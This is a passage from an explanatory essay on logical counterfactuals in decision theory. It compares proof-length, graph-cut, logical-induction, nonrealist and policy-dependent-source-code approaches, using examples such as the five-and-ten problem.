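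We can also change the result by adding an axiom that PA already proves. Suppose we add "A() = 5" for the program that tests 91. The theorems stay the same, but we can now refute A() = 10 almost immediately, so the proof of "if A() = 10, the program gets nothing" is about as short as the proof of "if A() = 10, the program gets ten dollars". The conjecture then no longer favours either statement. Changing the rules of inference could have a similar effect, since a single rule in one proof system may replace many lines in another. Garrabrant didn't specify the proof system or define "much shorter" exactly.

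Proof length depends on how we write arithmetic down, and it is hard to see why that should decide what an agent would get. Lewis's measure doesn't have this problem, because the size of a physical miracle doesn't depend on how anyone states the laws.

Lewis's ranking also applies to complete and consistent worlds, whereas short proofs give separate consequences that are not guaranteed to be consistent with one another. The revised conjecture assigns each statement a score between 0 and 1 by comparing the length of its proof with the length of its refutation, but the scores add up like probabilities only approximately and under certain conditions. *Counterfactual Induction* later developed proof-length counterfactuals into a method for assigning numbers to mathematical statements, which required generalising the notion of a probability distribution.

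### Cutting every route to the theorem

Another way to use proofs comes closer to the small miracle. Bunthut's *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals* represents arithmetic as a graph, with a point for every statement and a line between two statements if a single rule turns one into the other. The rules work in both directions, so the lines have no arrows. A proof is a path that ends at the statement it proves.

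To suppose that a theorem is false, Bunthut finds a set of statements that every proof of the theorem passes through, with no unnecessary members, and changes those. Changing only the theorem wouldn't be enough. If we replaced "A() = 5" with its negation, the old proof would still lead to "it is not the case that A() is not 5", and from there back to "A() = 5". Statements we can prove without using the set stay as they are. We then work out what follows from the changed statements, with restrictions that stop us from rebuilding the old proofs by another route.

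If we only compare proof lengths, anyone who searches long enough can still find the contradiction. The cut is supposed to make it impossible to reach. Bunthut thinks the approach might also explain why brief reasoning often gives sensible answers about impossible suppositions. The consequence may be closer to the supposition than to the axioms, so we find it before we find the proof that contradicts it.

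But Bunthut could not work out how to choose the set when someone supposes only a single falsehood, such as A() = 10. This is the same difficulty as choosing which step of the program to alter, since altering different steps could have different consequences for other programs. Bunthut suggests that the supposition alone may not determine a unique answer, and that we may need to know more about the context of the question.

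## Can an agent decide without supposing a false theorem?

Until the program that tests 91 has done its divisions, it hasn't established that A() is 5, so "A() = 10" is still an open possibility, like rain tomorrow. An agent that chooses at this stage may never have to suppose anything it knows to be false. Another way to avoid supposing a false theorem is to say that if the agent had acted differently, its program would have been different too.

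### Supposing only what is still open

The *epistemic criterion* allows an agent to use a logical counterfactual only if the supposition is consistent with what the agent explicitly knows. An agent that knows its own code has enough information to work out its output, but it knows the output explicitly only if it has stored the answer or could get it with negligible calculation.

The criterion is meant to keep suppositions local and to prevent explosion, which are separate aims. In the five-element model of arithmetic, for example, 2 + 2 = 5 didn't make everything true, but it still affected every number from 4 upwards.

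We can picture the agent's knowledge as a graph, with a point for each statement it knows and arrows for the inferences it has made. When the agent supposes something, it adds the supposition to the graph and marks it, and everything inferred from it, as hypothetical. For example, an agent wondering whether 3871 is prime adds "3871 is prime" as a hypothesis and infers that 11,613, which is 3 × 3871, is not prime. It doesn't know what the hypothesis implies about 2 + 2 or the days of the week, so it changes nothing there. When it later finds that 3871 is 7 × 553, it disconnects the hypothesis from the rest of the graph, along with anything that had no other support.

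The conclusion in this example would still hold without the hypothesis, because 11,613 is a multiple of 3 whether or not 3871 is prime. A clearer example is the inference that 11,613 has exactly two prime factors, 3 and 3871. This conclusion fails without the hypothesis, because the full factorisation is 3 × 7 × 7 × 79.

"3871 is prime" contradicts PA just as "2 + 2 = 5" does. The supposition stays local only because the agent hasn't yet made the inferences that would spread it, and the agent may find the contradiction if it keeps working out the consequences. The available suppositions also depend on the machine, since a calculation that takes a fast computer almost no time may take a slow one all day.

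While an agent is deciding, it can suppose each of its outputs in turn and work out what it would get. Once it knows its output, it has to give up the other suppositions. This does no harm if it learns its output only by finishing the comparison. But in the five-and-ten problem, the agent finds a proof, before it acts, that it will take the five dollars. Under the criterion, it can then no longer suppose that it takes the ten, though it still needs to do so to see that it would get more.

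People don't have this difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant imagine somebody who knows that she will take the ten dollars and asks what would happen if she took the five. She may think something absurd, such as that she would have to be blind, but she still sees that she would end up with less money. After people act, they also ask what they should have done, to do better next time, although they already know what they did.

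The criterion's second weakness is that an agent may not know about connections it needs. For example, a machine playing the prisoner's dilemma may not have discovered that its opponent runs a rewritten version of its own program. If it supposes that A() is "cooperate", nothing in its graph changes the opponent's move. The supposition is local and leads to no contradiction, but the agent defects because it doesn't know that its opponent is a copy.

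### Putting prices on unproved statements

An agent in this position also needs probabilities for the open possibilities, which ordinary probability theory can't provide. If one statement entails another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Since 1 + 1 = 2 entails every theorem of arithmetic, the agent would have to be as sure of each theorem as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, including theorems nobody has proved yet.

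*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to such statements. It works like a stock market in which each statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the statement's probability. A theorem prover slowly produces theorems, and the algorithm sets prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

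This condition forces the prices to follow patterns long before any proofs are found. For example, if nobody can efficiently predict the distant digits of π, about a tenth of them should still be sevens. If shares in "this digit is a 7" kept selling at 50 cents, a trader could keep selling them at a profit, so the price has to move towards 10 cents. The algorithm also learns that a program can't return both 0 and 1 on the same input. If shares in the two claims cost 70 and 60 cents, a trader could sell one of each for $1.30 and never pay out more than $1.

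We can calculate conditional probabilities from these prices. Suppose a share in "A() = 10" costs 20 cents, and a share in "A() = 10 and the program gets ten dollars" costs 19 cents. Then the probability of getting ten dollars, given that A() is 10, is 19/20, or 95%. The agent gets this estimate without imagining a world where arithmetic fails.

Garrabrant and colleagues see some reason to hope that estimates like this will be sensible. If you had asked a mathematician in 1993 what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, she would have talked about elliptic curves that lack modularity. Once the theorem was proved, logic also allowed the answer that 1 would equal 2, but the first answer seems much better. Until the proof reaches the market, prices have to allow for the theorem being false, and they are likely to be reasonable if the proof takes a long time to arrive.

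But they have no guarantee of this. The price of a false mathematical statement eventually falls to zero, and as it falls, small errors matter more. Suppose "A() = 10" now costs 0.1 cents and the combined statement should cost 0.09 cents, which gives a conditional probability of 90%. If the market instead prices the combined statement at 0.04 cents, an error of only 0.05 cents, the conditional probability drops to 40%. Traders have little to gain from correcting such a small error.

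Garrabrant and colleagues say that a better understanding of counterpossibles could improve decision algorithms, and that much work remains. Their algorithm is far too slow to use, and it has no way to prioritize the statements that matter for a decision.

Accurate conditional probabilities would not be enough either. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that takes the best option only when damaged by cosmic rays, and so rightly associates that option with damage. Uncertainty about mathematics doesn't help this agent.

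### No fact about what would have happened

Suppose a robot reads its own source code and then chooses X over Y. Later it runs a copy of the code on the same inputs, and the copy returns X. But while it was choosing, the robot thought it could choose Y. If this means that in some world the same code returns Y on the same inputs, the robot believed in a world where a theorem is false.

*Counterfactual nonrealism* avoids this by holding that there are facts about what the robot saw and did, but none about what would have happened. Before the robot acted, it didn't know what it would do, so several actions were possible from its point of view. It could use PA's weak conditionals to choose the action with the best result it could guarantee, as Soares and Fallenstein's agent does.

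A familiar pair of sentences shows what the nonrealist gives up. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, somebody else did" is true, because we know that somebody killed Kennedy. The nonrealist can keep this sentence, which is about what to conclude if we are wrong about Oswald. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, somebody else would have" is a counterfactual. It is probably false, but on the nonrealist's view no fact could make it true or false.

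The conditionals the robot used help only until it knows that it chose X. After that, every conditional that begins "if I chose Y" is true merely because its first half is false.

This makes it hard for one agent to judge another. Suppose an agent has to take five or ten dollars and hasn't finished its calculations. It has worked out that if it takes the ten, it gets ten dollars, and it has found no proof that it gets nothing. An inspector with a faster computer has already calculated that the agent will take the five, so for her "if it takes the ten, it gets ten dollars" and "if it takes the ten, it gets nothing" are both true. She wants to say the agent is making a mistake, but her conditionals give her no reason to.

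The nonrealist might answer that the better-informed of the two points of view is right. This works for most disagreements, but here the inspector's extra knowledge makes her conditionals useless. She could instead set aside her knowledge of the output and reason as the agent does. But setting aside that fact alone isn't enough, because she could recover it from the code, and if she sets aside too much, she will excuse mistakes that the agent should have noticed. She therefore has to choose which facts to keep, and nonrealism includes no rule for choosing them.

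These conditionals also cause trouble when an agent plans how to respond to news it hasn't received. Suppose there is a 50% chance of bad news, and the agent thinks that if the news is bad there is only a 1% chance that it will dance. It considers the plan "if the news is bad, I dance". In PA, this conditional is true whenever the news is good. Its probability is therefore 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505, of which only 0.005 comes from cases where the news is bad. Given that the conditional is true, the chance of bad news is about 1%, so the agent seems almost to guarantee good news by adopting a plan to dance at bad news.

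The nonrealist can avoid this by having the agent choose only after the news arrives. But an agent that never plans for news it might have received does worse in other cases. Demski and Garrabrant describe a game where Alice draws a card, equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who is good at working out how she thinks, then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars.

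If Alice draws a low card, she loses nothing by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws one, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 50% every time and she loses only 25 cents. To play this way, she has to hide a low card because of what would have happened if it had been high, even though she can see that it is low.

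We could replace the troublesome conditionals with conditional probabilities. Under the usual definition, an agent that is certain it won't do something has to divide by zero to calculate probabilities given that it does. But some philosophers, including Hajek, think that conditional probability is more basic than ordinary probability. An agent could then be certain that it won't take the ten dollars and still expect ten dollars given that it takes them. This might avoid both the five-and-ten problem and the troll's bridge, but we would still need to explain what makes such expectations reasonable.

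Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point about the idea that agents invent their counterfactuals. They say the idea "doesn't dissolve the mystery", because intelligent agents do something when they make decisions, and we don't know what it is. This seems right, because even if there is no fact about what would have happened, some ways of imagining an action lead the agent to ten dollars and others lead to five.

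### A different program instead of a different theorem

In *Policy-dependent source code*, by contrast, if the robot had chosen Y, it would have had different code and would have read that code instead of its actual code. A policy is a complete plan that assigns an action to everything an agent might observe. The robot's actual policy is to choose X after reading its code, so if it had chosen Y, it would have had a different policy, and the same code can't produce two policies.

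On this view, the robot went wrong by holding fixed what it had seen. In the world where it chooses Y, the original code still returns X, but the robot isn't running that code, so no theorem has to be false.

As in Dorr's theory, the laws stay the same and the past changes. But Dorr's past differs only microscopically until shortly before the act, whereas here somebody wrote a different program, perhaps years earlier. Their choice must have had different causes, going back to different chance events or initial conditions, if not different laws. This is a backtracking counterfactual, and Lewis would rank a late fault in a transistor above it. The earlier change has the advantage of also affecting any copies of the code and any predictions based on it.

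The proposal is less clear about machines with no common origin, such as the calculators that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine humans and aliens building independently. Suppose the robot knows that a distant machine runs the same program by coincidence. The proposal doesn't determine whether the distant machine's code would also have been different if the robot's had been. If so, the robot should cooperate with that machine in a prisoner's dilemma, and otherwise it should defect.

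The proposal does help with spurious proofs. The agent in the five-and-ten problem dismissed the ten dollars after proving from its code that it wouldn't take them. An agent that accepts policy-dependent source code thinks its code would have been different if it had taken the ten dollars, so the proof doesn't apply to that case. It therefore doesn't need to play chicken with the universe.

To evaluate an action, however, the agent has to know what the different code would be. Here are three programs that would return 10 on input 91:

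| Replacement program | What else changes? |
|---|---|
| The original, with an added line that returns 10 if the input is 91 | Nothing |
| The original, but it never tries 7 as a divisor | It also returns 10 on 49, 77, 119 and many other inputs |
| A program that always returns 10 | It returns 10 on every input that isn't prime |

The choice often doesn't affect the result, because the payoff depends only on what the program returns this time. But a predictor who first tests the code on 77 would notice the second and third programs and not the first.

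The first program is quite like a small miracle. It is possible, it makes an exception in one place, and it leaves every other output unchanged. Pearl supposes changes in much the same way in his account of causal models. But a small change to the code may require a larger change to history, since a programmer would need some reason to single out 91. An odd exception can also affect the payoff. For example, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, and a line inserted only to make the agent cross may count as a dumb reason.

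### Left or right

Another difficulty with demanding a consistent world is that the most plausible one may have little to do with the choice. Suppose an agent has chosen between left and right many times. Left always gives 10 and right always gives 5, so the agent has learned to go left. To find out what would happen if it went right, it imagines the most probable world where its code makes it go right after all this experience.

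Sensible programmers would not normally write such code for an agent that would face this choice every day, but they might if they expected the choice to be very rare. So the most probable world may be one where the choice is very rare and the agent's experience so far is a fluke. In that world, going right may usually yield 100. If the agent bases its decision on that world, it will go right in the real one and get 5.

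A defender can answer that holding the code fixed is at least as strange. If an agent that seems to want as much money as possible goes right, there are three explanations:

- going right really does earn the most money
- the agent wants something other than money
- the agent doesn't consistently pursue any goal.

If we suppose that the agent goes right but still has the code of a perfect money-maximiser, only the first explanation remains, even though going left obviously pays more. The other two explanations are much easier to believe. An agent that plans to go right on its hundredth turn should expect to discover that its code isn't a perfect maximiser's.

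The objection is about relevance, so this reply doesn't answer it, though it would be a good answer to the question of which world is easiest to believe in. The agent wants to know what choosing right yields in the actual world, and it doesn't learn that from a believable world where right yields 100.

The objection becomes sharper if we imagine a list of programs that nearly always go left. Program N goes right only when it has taken at least N turns and has gone right on at most one in N of them. Suppose the worlds that produce these programs vary widely, and one in ten is far better than ours. One of the first ten or so programs is then quite likely to be in a very good world.

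Suppose program 10 is the one with the very good world. When the agent has gone right on only 10% of its turns, program 10 would go right next, so the agent is tempted to do the same. If it does, the share of turns on which it has gone right rises above 10%, then falls as it goes left, and the temptation returns. The agent never settles on going left much more than 90% of the time, so it earns about 9.5 a turn when it could earn 10. The argument depends on a guess about which worlds produce such programs, but the proposal gives no reason to reject that guess.

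An agent that thinks this way treats its choice as evidence of what kind of agent it is and what kind of world made it. The defender accepts that this resembles the smoking lesion. One remedy is to require that the replacement program run in a world where going right still yields 5. The agent then goes left, as it should. But this remedy ranks worlds by how well they preserve the facts that matter to the choice, so somebody has to specify those facts.

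Choosing a different replacement program doesn't help if the payoff depends on the code itself. Gallow's bets on the initial conditions of the universe can be adapted to show this. Suppose an agent is certain that its code is a particular text, T. Bet a pays $10 if its code is T and nothing otherwise. Bet b pays $1 if its code is T and $11 otherwise. On this view, the agent would have had different code if it had taken the other bet. So, as in Gallow's version, b looks better by $1 whichever bet the agent takes, even though it is certain that a pays $10 and b pays $1. To get the sensible answer, the agent has to hold its code fixed while it considers each bet, and for one of the two bets that means supposing a false theorem.
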